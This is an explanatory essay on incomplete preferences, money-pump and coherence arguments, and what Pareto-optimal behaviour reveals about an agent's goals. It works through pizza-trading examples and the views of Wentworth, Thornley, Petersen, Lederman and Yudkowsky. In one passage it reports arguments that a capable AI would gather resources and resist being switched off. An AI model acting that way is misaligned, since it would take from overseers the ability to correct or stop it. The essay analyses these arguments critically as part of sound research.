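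In a simplified version of their situation, John and David start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and then receive one offer. If they have mushroom, they can exchange it for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, they can exchange it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first exchange and David vetoes the second, so they always keep what they started with. David's expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, and John's is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

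Suppose they agree in advance to waive both vetoes. They end with anchovy if they started with mushroom, and with pepperoni if they started with anchovy. David expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5, and John expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. Both gain, because pepperoni replaces mushroom and anchovy is as likely as before.

The deal can fail if the starting probabilities are different. Suppose anchovy is three times as likely as mushroom. With vetoes, David expects 2.5 and John 1.25. Without vetoes, John expects 2.5 but David only 2.25, so David won't sign. His expectation falls because the two of them give up anchovy three times as often as they gain it.

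Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the waiver. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. The chance of ending with anchovy is then ¼ + ¾ × ⅔ = ¾, the same as before, and the remaining ¼ chance moves from mushroom to pepperoni. David now expects 2.75 and John 1.5. If mushroom were the more likely start, John's waiver would be randomised instead of David's.

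Other probabilities would also work. If David loses his veto with probability q, his expected utility is 3 − 0.75q and John's is 1 + 1.5q, so both gain whenever q is between 1/6 and 2/3. This range depends on the exact utilities, but at q = 1/3 the contract benefits any two people who both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, whatever they think of anchovy.

The contract also fits the earlier theorem about weights. When q = 1/3, the result maximises a weighted sum in which David's utility counts twice as much as John's. Under these weights, anchovy and pepperoni each score 7 and mushroom scores 4, so the sum is maximised however often David gives up anchovy for pepperoni, as long as they never keep mushroom.

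### From toppings to a general claim

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences *strongly incomplete* if it prefers some option x⁺ to another option x but doesn't rank some third option y against either. In the example, x is mushroom, x⁺ is pepperoni and y is anchovy. They argue that such an agent can always gain by committing to fill some of the gaps in its preferences, possibly at random.

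1. With probability p, the agent commits to accepting y in exchange for x. With probability q, it commits to accepting x⁺ in exchange for y. Raising p makes y a more frequent outcome, and raising q makes it less frequent.
2. Set both probabilities to 1. If y is now more frequent than it was originally, lower p until the frequency is back where it started. If y is less frequent, lower q instead. Because the frequency changes continuously, some value restores it exactly.
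3. The only net effect is that some probability has moved from x to x⁺, which the agent prefers.

They then show that preferences without such a trio have a utility function. In that case, if the agent ranks neither x against y nor y against z, it doesn't rank x against z either. We can therefore sort the options into groups whose members the agent doesn't rank against each other. Given any two groups, the agent prefers every option in one to every option in the other, so we can number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

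As long as a trio remains, some further commitment would be an improvement. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent that takes every improvement must become a utility maximiser, unless bargaining breaks down. They also challenge economists by arguing that if a market really has no single utility function, someone could make money by designing the missing contracts and charging its members a share of the gains.

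They present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it:

- *Steps to something better.* If many vegetarians want to exchange sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is worth more than its taste. The argument should then use the value of holding each pizza at each moment, which changes as time runs out and as news about offers arrives. The contract would have to be a policy that responds to such news.
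- *Inconsistent foresight.* The members ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they sign. This makes more sense if somebody else, such as a designer or an evolutionary process, sets the agent's preferences in advance.
- *Different beliefs.* If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, no single pair of probabilities may suit both. They might be able to make up for this with bets, as Alice and Bob did.

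They also acknowledge in the comments that if one of the two exchanges can never happen, there is nothing to trade. One commenter gave an example in which David is dead whether John is in prison or free. Prison is worse for John and makes no difference to David. To use the contract, John and David would have to pass through an outcome in which John is dead and David is alive, and then reverse it.

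Another commenter objected that a randomised contract completes the agent's preferences only some of the time. In the version with anchovy three times as likely, David keeps his veto in two draws out of three, and the gap between anchovy and pepperoni remains. Wentworth replied that the contract only has to show that an agent with the original preferences missed an improvement, not that it is the best possible contract.

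That reply seems right, and the remaining gap does no harm among these three toppings, because anchovy and pepperoni score equally under the weights that fit the contract. But if a slightly better anchovy pizza became available, and the agent didn't rank it against pepperoni either, there would be a new trio of options and the pair would need another contract.

### Looking ahead instead of signing a contract

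Thornley objected that John and David lose out because of their veto rule, and that an agent can drop this rule without filling in the gaps in its preferences. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposed the *Caprice Rule*. Under this rule, the agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something at least as good on each of its utility functions and better on at least one, and chooses freely among the rest. The Caprice Rule thus applies the Pareto test to whole plans, whereas the veto rule applies it to single trades.

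The Caprice Rule protects the agent from two kinds of loss. First, the agent never settles for something worse than an option it has already turned down. If it gives up x for y and someone then offers it x⁻, a slightly worse version of x, it refuses, even though it doesn't rank x⁻ against y. Second, it never settles for something worse than an option it can still reach. Suppose it has mushroom, prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and knows that it can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule it would keep the mushroom, but under the Caprice Rule it accepts the anchovy and may then keep that or exchange it for pepperoni.

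The agent still has gaps in its preferences. When no future trade is at stake, it always chooses pepperoni over mushroom, but it may choose either option when offered anchovy and one of the other two.

The Caprice Rule works only if the agent knows what offers are coming, but Thornley argues that this doesn't help Wentworth and Lorell. An agent that doesn't foresee the offer of pepperoni will keep its mushroom, but like someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won, it won't know that it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. An agent that does foresee the offer can use the rule. Either way, the agent has no reason of its own to fill the gaps in its preferences.

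This leaves the case in which a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that filling gaps can help there, though not always. Suppose the agent must choose between x and y. In half the cases, choosing y would later let it get x⁺, and in the other half, choosing x would later let it get y⁺. If it can't tell these cases apart, it misses an improvement half the time, whatever it chooses. If the first kind of case occurs 60% of the time, always choosing y reduces the failures to 40%. The only way to reduce them further is to give the agent foresight, and then it no longer needs a fixed preference between x and y.

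### When the offers are uncertain

Wentworth replied that foresight isn't enough, because an agent can think carefully about the future and still not know which trades it will be able to make. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, they may not know whether they will later be able to trade for pepperoni.

Thornley answers by treating the first trade as a lottery. Suppose John and David have mushroom and plan to accept anchovy, then exchange it for pepperoni if they can. If the chance of a pepperoni offer is 60%, the plan has an expected value of 2.4 for David and 2.2 for John, while keeping mushroom gives David 1 and John 2. The plan is therefore a Pareto improvement, and the Caprice Rule excludes keeping mushroom. If the chance is 40%, David expects 2.6 but John expects only 1.8, so the pair don't rank the plan against mushroom, and neither choice is dominated.

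A third commenter thought that keeping mushroom was a mistake even then, because the plan leads either to pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or to anchovy, which is not worse. The commenter imagined being left with mushroom and regretting not getting pepperoni. But Thornley showed that an agent that always follows this reasoning ends up with circular preferences. Suppose a coin decides the outcome of each of the following options, and the agent doesn't rank any version of x against any version of y.

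| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | y |
| 2 | y⁻ | x⁺ |
| 3 | x | x |
| 4 | x⁻ | y⁺ |

Option 1 is better than option 2 after heads and not worse after tails. By the same standard, option 2 beats option 3, option 3 beats option 4, and option 4 beats option 1. An outcome that is merely "not worse" can't count as equally good, because the two outcomes may be unranked (a gap) rather than equal (a tie).

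Wentworth also suspected that Thornley's counterexamples rely on small, artificial decision problems in which most trades have no chance of happening. Thornley concedes that the agent in these examples never actively wants to keep its gaps and is at most indifferent to filling them. If the agent comes to prefer x to y, it will choose x when offered both, and it currently sees nothing wrong with that choice. So it has no obvious reason to protect its gaps, even if it has no reason to fill them either. Timothy L. Williamson has argued that agents often would want to keep their gaps, because a new preference between two options can lead to bad choices among others, but the brief version of this argument didn't convince Thornley.

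### Whether averages can settle a comparison

These replies assume that an agent with gaps compares lotteries by their expected scores. Lederman gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose someone wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. They don't rank their current holdings against gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or against losing two apples and gaining four oranges. A coin flip between these trades has an expected gain of one apple and one orange, which they would prefer to no change. But either trade would leave them with something they don't prefer to what they had.

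Under Lederman's principle of *Negative Dominance*, nobody should strictly prefer one lottery to another unless they strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. When preferences are complete, every plausible theory satisfies this principle. But Lederman proves that the principle conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences have enough gaps and some natural assumptions about those gaps hold. Lederman then constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence.

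The same conflict arises in the running example. For the agent that gives the first objective between 40% and 60% of the weight, C and D each have a weighted sum that ranges from 3.8 to 5.2, while the sum for E is always 4. The agent therefore ranks neither C nor D above E. But an even chance of C or D has an expected sum of 4.5 at every weight in the range, so the agent should prefer the coin toss to E if it goes by expected scores, which Negative Dominance forbids.

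If the agent can toss the coin 100 times and add up the scores, the total has about an 87% chance of dominating 100 rounds of E. Lederman's principle, Negative Dominance, then no longer forbids a preference for tossing, because some of the possible totals are better. The principle is therefore most persuasive for a single choice that the agent can't repeat. People who share the risk might also disagree with the principle. If the two objectives are the utilities of Alice and Bob, both expect to gain from the toss, and someone who chooses E on their behalf must overrule them both.

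This objection mostly doesn't apply to the pizza contract. At q = 1/3, the contract moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. Lederman shows that Negative Dominance is compatible with preferring every shift of this kind. But contracts with other values of q rely on averaging utilities across outcomes that the pair don't rank. The hyperplane theorem does too, because it assumes that a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities.

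### A formal rule for agents with gaps

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves several results that support Thornley. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His only requirement on the preferences themselves is that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference, so they needn't be complete or even transitive.

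Short-sighted agents of this kind avoid being forced into a loss when there is no uncertainty, since that would require a cycle containing a strict preference. They may still take a loss, because nothing in their preferences stops them from exchanging x for y and then y for x⁻, which is worse than x. Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, prevents this. At each point, the agent looks at the plans that are still open and acceptable to it, and chooses one that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never ends up with a dominated plan, however large the decision problem is. This also holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A version in which the agent reasons backwards from the end of the problem doesn't need this condition.

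Petersen then asks whether the rule gradually turns the agent into one with complete preferences. This can happen to some extent when the agent discovers possibilities it had never considered. Suppose it chooses y over x⁺, which it doesn't rank against y, and then unexpectedly gets an offer to exchange y for x. It has to refuse, because x is worse than the x⁺ it turned down. An observer might think it prefers y to x, although it has no such preference.

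Petersen shows that the effect is limited. If the discoveries only reveal new routes to options the agent already knew about, its choices remain as free as before. The discoveries may instead reveal new options. In that case, suppose all the options can be sorted into groups so that the agent ranks any two options in the same group but never ranks options from different groups. If the agent's preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, it can always choose freely among the best options from all the groups, which include at least one from each group.

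### What avoiding dominated plans requires

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so it has just completed its preferences all at once. Petersen replied that choosing a plan is different from preferring it. For example, if a hungry and thirsty mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, we can predict where it will end up once it starts walking, but it could just as well have gone the other way.

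The pizza example helps separate these two claims. In the version with equal starting probabilities, John and David have four possible plans, apart from lotteries.

| If they start with mushroom | If they start with anchovy | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | Keep it | 2 | 1.5 |
| Take anchovy | Take pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Keep it | Take pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Take anchovy | Keep it | 3 | 1 |

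Only the plan in the first row is dominated, but John and David can't reliably avoid it by waiting to see which pizza they get. By then only one offer is left, and they don't rank it against what they have, so the Caprice Rule allows either choice. They might keep mushroom in one case and anchovy in the other, and these two choices make up the dominated plan. To be safe, they must choose a plan before the pizza arrives and stick to it. Petersen points out that agents who do this, known as *resolute* choosers, avoid dominated plans by construction.

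Resoluteness is also less demanding for an agent with gaps than for one with circular preferences. As Thornley notes, an agent with circular preferences sometimes has to choose an option it strictly disprefers to follow its plan. An agent with gaps never has to, because its plan only decides between options it doesn't rank.

Each of the three undominated plans also maximises some utility function. The second row has the largest sum of utilities, the third has the highest utility for John, and the fourth has the highest for David. The hyperplane theorem extends this to any decision problem with lotteries, provided each member maximises expected utility. Whichever undominated plan the agent follows, some set of weights will fit everything it does, which supports Wentworth's description of its behaviour.

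Petersen offers a test to show that an agent's gaps can still affect its choices. If it can choose among x, x⁺ and y, it may take y. If it can choose among x⁺, y and y⁺, it may take x⁺. No utility function fits both choices. The first requires y to be at least as good as x⁺, and the second requires x⁺ to be at least as good as y⁺, but y⁺ is better than y.

But if the agent keeps what it takes both times, and only the combination matters, it ends up with x⁺ and y when it could have had x⁺ and y⁺. A plan covering both choices would have ruled this out, for the same reason that Robert needs one price per life across all his programmes. So the test reveals a gap only if the agent treats the two choices as separate problems or didn't foresee the second one.

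An agent can therefore avoid dominated plans without complete preferences, but only if it compares whole plans in advance and keeps to the one it picks. The gaps in its preferences then affect which plan it picks, and the more decisions the plan covers, the fewer other choices they can affect. Wentworth and Lorell are right that an agent that vetoes trades one at a time can gain by filling its gaps, but an agent that already commits to an undominated plan gains nothing further by doing so. The two positions are close in practice, since Wentworth and Lorell themselves suggest that the contract should be a commitment to a policy.

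## Judging what Pareto-optimal behaviour reveals about an agent's goals

If an agent can use lotteries and keeps to an undominated policy, some set of weights fits everything it does. Several writers have used results of this kind to predict how very capable agents will behave, including advanced AI systems. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. A capable agent leaves no Pareto improvement untaken.
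2. An agent that leaves none untaken acts as if it maximised the expected value of one utility function.
3. So we can treat a capable agent as having a single goal.

Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he writes that failing to fit the pattern of an expected utility maximiser "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2007, using the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. In the version in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, each taxi ride costs $50, so the traveller pays $150 to go full circle and end up back where they started.

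Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI is fairly modest: if we can't see an advanced system running in circles, probabilities and utilities are the obvious default for describing it. Other writers argue further that such a system would gather resources and resist being switched off. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) reconstructs the reasoning that a highly intelligent agent that pursues goals will probably be better than us at achieving them, so any mismatch between its goals and ours is a serious risk.

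### Whether capable agents take every improvement

The argument works even if the agent doesn't know any decision theory. According to Arbital, the agent may notice that it is wasting money on taxis, its programmers may notice, or its training may reward versions of it that waste less. Developers put this kind of pressure on AI systems when they train them on long tasks and reward the results.

But finding improvements takes effort, and Arbital accepts that no real agent has the resources to be perfectly consistent. Suppose an agent estimates the probability that a mathematical statement A is true, and is then asked for the probability that A and another statement, B, are both true. The agent sees that B would help to prove A, and gives the pair a higher probability than it gave A alone. The estimates conflict, because A and B can't be more likely to both be true than A is to be true, but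 each estimate was reasonable given the thinking the agent had done so far.

Arbital therefore makes a weaker claim, that humans won't be able to predict any large inconsistency in an advanced agent's behaviour. The agent can find and correct any inconsistency that we can find easily. Possible exceptions include inconsistencies that do no harm, and systems that get their power from running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware and can't modify themselves.

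"No improvement that a human can point out" is a much lower standard than "no improvement". With 50 indivisible goods to divide, neither we nor the agent may be able to tell whether a better division exists. But the theorem about weights still holds approximately if the agent falls only slightly short of Pareto optimality. Suppose the attainable scores form a convex set, and no attainable point beats the agent's current one by more than ε on every objective. Then there are weights adding up to 1 for which the agent's weighted sum is within ε of the maximum. The earlier proof works if we let Q contain only the points that are better by more than ε on every objective.

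In the running example with lotteries, E scores (4, 4), and no lottery beats it by more than 0.5 on both objectives. With weights of ½ and ½, E's weighted sum is 4 and the maximum is 4.5, so an agent that picks E nearly maximises this sum. An agent that picks C, which scores (8, 1), reaches the maximum, but the two agents would treat the second objective very differently. So even if we know that an agent comes close to maximising something, we may know little about what it will do.

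Sometimes an agent knows about an improvement but can't take it because it can't bind its later self or the other parties. In other cases, the improvement isn't worth the trouble. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites an argument by Bales (2023) that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits.

### Whether a loss counts as a loss

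It is harder to say whether an agent with circular preferences has a reason of its own to change. Arbital assumes that the taxi passenger consistently prefers more money, even though the passenger's preferences about cities are inconsistent. Without that assumption, it is unclear what the passenger has lost, since each ride seemed worth more than $50 at the time. It is also unclear why the passenger should now trust the judgement that $150 matters over the three judgements that the rides were worth it.

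Even one inconsistency can spread. Suppose an agent considers an apple exactly as good as $1 and exactly as good as $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and by its own comparisons it is no worse off. It is therefore implicitly indifferent between $2 and $1, and by repeating the swaps, between many other sums. If it also values bread at a fixed price, it is implicitly indifferent between bread and many sums too. Such an agent can't say whether becoming consistent would be an improvement, because its comparisons support either answer. Grace also doubts that a truly inconsistent creature must, by its own standards, want to reform.

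Pressure toward consistency can instead come from outside the agent. Grace suggests that whoever designs or selects an agent has a reason to make it consistent, and that consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. No one knows how strong these pressures are, but hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution haven't made humans consistent.

Outside pressure also brings in someone else's objectives. In an online discussion of the argument, one participant imagined a class of teenagers trading pretend shares. They don't care how much pretend money they end up with, and only want the prices to show their favourite silly numbers. Anyone who did care about the money would find easy profits everywhere. Another participant replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money and leave the prices to more serious traders. That is probably right about the prices, but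 losing pretend money gives the teenagers no reason to start caring about it.

The claim that capable agents take every Pareto improvement is easiest to defend when the agent already has a list of objectives, each with a consistent score. A lower score on one objective, with no gain on the others, is then clearly a loss.

### What the theorems assume

Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem supports the step from avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility. He went through the results that people usually cite, which are often called *coherence theorems*. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* defines these as results showing that an agent must be consistent in some respect or else incur some penalty.

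| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries that obey the four axioms, including completeness | The agent maximises expected utility |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar axioms, but no given probabilities | The agent acts as if it had both probabilities and utilities |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent that bets according to its degrees of belief | If these break the rules of probability, some set of bets guarantees a loss |
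| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions | We can translate them into probabilities |
| Wald | A payoff for every action in every state of the world | An undominated policy maximises expected payoff under some prior |

Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey, or Cox. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they restrict only beliefs. Wald's theorem comes closest, but it assumes payoffs that already rank every outcome. Arbital also lists "a quantitative utility function on outcomes" among its assumptions.

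The hyperplane theorem has the same limitation, because it assumes that each objective has a numerical score and that only expected scores matter. An agent with five objectives therefore starts with five utility functions, and the theorem combines them into one. That is a substantial result, but it can't show that an agent must have utility functions.

Yudkowsky never claimed to have proved the general result. In a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he describes the essay's examples as intuitive arguments that "a coherence theorem ought to exist". He names Wald's theorem as the real argument in the essay, but admits he does not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

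### Theorems about agents that nobody can drain of money

A commenter replied to Thornley that any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some assumptions, and offered a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said didn't exist. Suppose that for any two situations, an agent quotes the most it would pay to move from the first to the second. A negative quote means it wants to be paid. Nobody can drain the agent's money by leading it in a circle if its quotes on every round trip add up to zero or less. Under that condition, an agent that would pay to move from x to y and from y to z must demand payment to move from z back to x.

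Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, so it still allows gaps between an agent's buying and selling prices. Suppose the agent would pay at most $1 to exchange x for y, and demands at least $3 to exchange y for x. Anyone who traded with it in both directions would lose at least $2, so nobody can exploit it. Its prices are consistent with y being worth anywhere from $1 to $3 more than x.

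Such an agent can still miss an improvement. Suppose it owns one x and one y, and receives two offers. The first would give it a y in exchange for its x and $1.50. The second would give it an x and $2.50 in exchange for a y. It refuses both, since the first price is too high and the second too low. Accepting both would have left it with the same goods and an extra dollar. An agent that considers the two offers together can take the dollar without deciding what y is worth, so the gap in its preferences can remain.

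The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tried to close the gaps more directly, in a 2022 book that gives a money-pump argument for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls it the most extensive version of these arguments, and notes that Gustafsson argues for completeness first and then relies on it to argue for the other axioms. But the money pump for completeness relies on the agent making a pair of swaps that its preferences don't require and that Thornley's and Petersen's rules for unranked options prevent.

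### The Allais paradox

The independence axiom is also open to dispute. Yudkowsky defends it with an adapted version of the Allais paradox. Given a choice between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, most people choose the certain million. Given a choice between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, most choose the 45% chance.

No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9u($5m). Halving both sides gives 0.5u($1m) > 0.45u($5m), so the 50% chance of $1 million should be better too.

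Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by imagining a switch that starts at a certain $1 million and can be moved to a 90% chance of $5 million. A coin toss will decide whether the player gets the prize the switch shows or nothing. Before the toss, the player is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch. If the player wins the toss, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back. The player would have been better off leaving the switch alone, however the coin landed.

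But a player with these preferences could move the switch and then leave it there. That plan costs a penny and isn't dominated, because it offers a chance of $5 million that the original setting doesn't. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that agents must obey the independence axiom if they always carry out their plans and judge each choice only by what is still possible. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990), in which agents stick to their original plan, drops the second condition.

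Resolute choice requires a player who wins the toss to keep the gamble, despite now preferring the certain million. Gustafsson objects to requiring agents to act against their current preferences. A player who can't act that way could foresee the temptation and plan around it, but that can be wasteful. Suppose the switch starts at the 90% gamble and can still be moved. The player might pay someone to lock it there, though anyone able to leave the switch alone would get the same gamble for free.

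An agent that avoids losses must obey the independence axiom only if we add an assumption about how agents carry out plans. An agent that can bind itself to a plan has less need to obey the axiom, but many arguments that capable agents will reach Pareto optima depend on this ability.

### One policy and many possible policies

Thornley's criticism is compatible with the result that some weights fit any undominated policy, because the criticism concerns an agent's preferences and the hyperplane theorem concerns a single choice. Suppose an agent doesn't rank C against D, and commits to C. Weights that favour the first objective fit this choice. If the agent had committed to D instead, we would have inferred weights that favour the other objective, although its preferences would have been the same.

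A policy that covers the agent's whole life makes the inferred weights fit more of its behaviour, but the weights still depend on which policies were available. Wei Dai objected to Nisan that the same decision procedure can lead to different weights when the available options differ. So a utility function that fits what the agent did may not fit what it would do in other circumstances, and predicting its behaviour in a new situation requires one that does.

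### Fitting a weighted sum and computing one

Even in its strongest form, the argument is about how an agent acts, and we can infer little from it about how the agent thinks. Carlsmith (2022) notes in *On expected utility* that philosophers who favour expected utility generally claim only that ideally rational agents act *like* maximisers, not that these agents calculate expected utilities for every decision.

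The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose two robots have always gone through the left-hand door, which has always led to the highest weighted sum. One computes the sum and the other follows a fixed rule, but we can't tell which is which from their past behaviour. If someone swaps the rooms behind the doors and tells both robots, the one that computes the sum will go right, while the other will keep going left.

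Grace uses an example with two parked cars to show why an agent's internal workings matter. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are stuck because they disagree about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We expect the second car to drive off once its passengers settle their argument. An agent with conflicting preferences may likewise change its behaviour later, even if some utility function fits everything it has done so far.

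### Objectives about whole histories

A larger problem is that, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot only twitches, and a utility function gives it 1 point at every moment if it makes the movement it actually makes after everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. The robot gets the highest possible total, and any other behaviour gets less.

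The same trick works on Pareto-optimality. In the running example, A scores (2, 2), and both B and E dominate it. If we add a third objective that scores 1 for A and 0 for everything else, A scores (2, 2, 1) and nothing dominates it. With weights of 1, 1 and 6, A also has the largest weighted sum, 10, while C and D have 9. An observer who may add any objective can make any option optimal, so saying that an agent takes every Pareto improvement rules out no behaviour until we fix the list of objectives.

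Carlsmith replies that it isn't trivial for a given set of *preferences* to fit a utility function, since circular preferences don't fit any. It is harder to tell what a physical system prefers, or whether it has preferences at all. Carlsmith doubts that a man who twitches uncontrollably really prefers a world in which he twitches in exactly that way. If one button would create that world and another would create a world in which he was healthy, he would twitch until he hit one at random.

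*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* instead limits what the utility function can depend on. Suppose a robot can move from any room of a building to any other at each step, and only its final room matters. If the robot always stays where it is and this behaviour is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall, because a robot that starts in the kitchen could end up in the hall but doesn't. By the same reasoning, the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen. The two rooms must therefore be equally good, and so must every other pair.

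In general, a policy can be optimal for some assignment of unequal values to the final states unless inconsistencies like this one link all those states together. The proof assumes that the robot knows where it is. It also assumes that rewards along the way don't count, because such rewards could justify any policy. It doesn't require trades or anyone trying to exploit the agent.

Staying put need not be a mistake, though. Suppose a two-member committee controls the robot, and whenever one member gains from a move, the other loses by the same amount. Staying in any room is then Pareto-optimal. The weights that fit this behaviour are equal, so the utility function we infer gives every room the same value, even though both members may care a great deal about where the robot goes.

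*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* concludes that consistency is a nontrivial requirement when an agent tries to influence things far away in time or space. A critic in the comments accepted the theorem but asked why we should expect an advanced AI to have goals of that kind. The reply was that a system must approximate a maximiser over distant outcomes to make and carry out long-term plans that strongly shape them. That is plausible, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the system has such plans. *coherence of caches and agents* makes a similar proposal about the far future, and a commenter there asked what separates the near future from the far.

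Grace offers a different reply to Shah, which is that some kinds of behaviour may be more likely for a maximiser even if none is impossible. Suppose an agent sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen. If it becomes more consistent, it is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop a desire for one particular sequence of red and blue. It will then pursue much the same things as before, with less waste. Grace thinks that pressure towards consistency therefore makes agents at least somewhat more goal-directed, but presents this as a guess about probabilities. This seems a better basis for predictions about AI than the theorems, because evidence about how real systems change could support or undermine it.

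### What the agent wants

We supply the theorem's list of objectives, so we can't use it to find out what an agent's objectives are. At most, it shows how the agent trades off the objectives on our list.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its beliefs, which makes its goals even harder to infer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of blocking the highway would do the same. Levine wants mathematicians to define goals and beliefs precisely enough for us to measure them in AI systems.

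We may also have a choice about what to call an objective. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the players want only money, every division of the whole sum is Pareto-optimal, but people often settle on a fair one. *Conceptual problems with utility functions* concludes that some of an agent's values lie in how it chooses among optima, so a utility function can't contain them all. A critic replied that we could add fairness to the utility function. Both descriptions fit the same offers, so we can't tell from the offers which is right.

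### Questions to ask about such an argument

Suppose someone claims that an AI shopping assistant never wastes its user's money, and that it must therefore have a single goal. These questions help to test the claim:

- *Which objectives?* The claim mentions only money. The assistant might be careless with the user's time or privacy, and nobody would notice if those aren't on the list. If the list may include the assistant's exact sequence of actions, the claim is empty.
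- *Which option set?* Choosing well among the offers it received doesn't show that the assistant would have chosen well among the offers it could have looked for. Its apparent exchange rates may also change when the shops do.
- *Whose beliefs?* A gym membership may be a waste to a user who expects to move house and a bargain to an assistant that doesn't. If the assistant serves two people who disagree about the facts, its weights may have to shift as evidence comes in.
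- *Judged when?* Insurance can be a good purchase beforehand and look like a waste a year later. Separate purchases can each seem reasonable even though a different combination would have been better.
- *Are lotteries allowed?* Without them, an undominated choice may not maximise any weighted sum. With them, the argument also assumes that the user cares about expected scores, which is doubtful if one bad outcome would be ruinous.
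- *Are all options ranked?* The assistant may have no view on whether a cheaper phone is better than a more durable one. If it always buys the cheaper phone, we can find weights that fit, but it might as easily have adopted the opposite policy.
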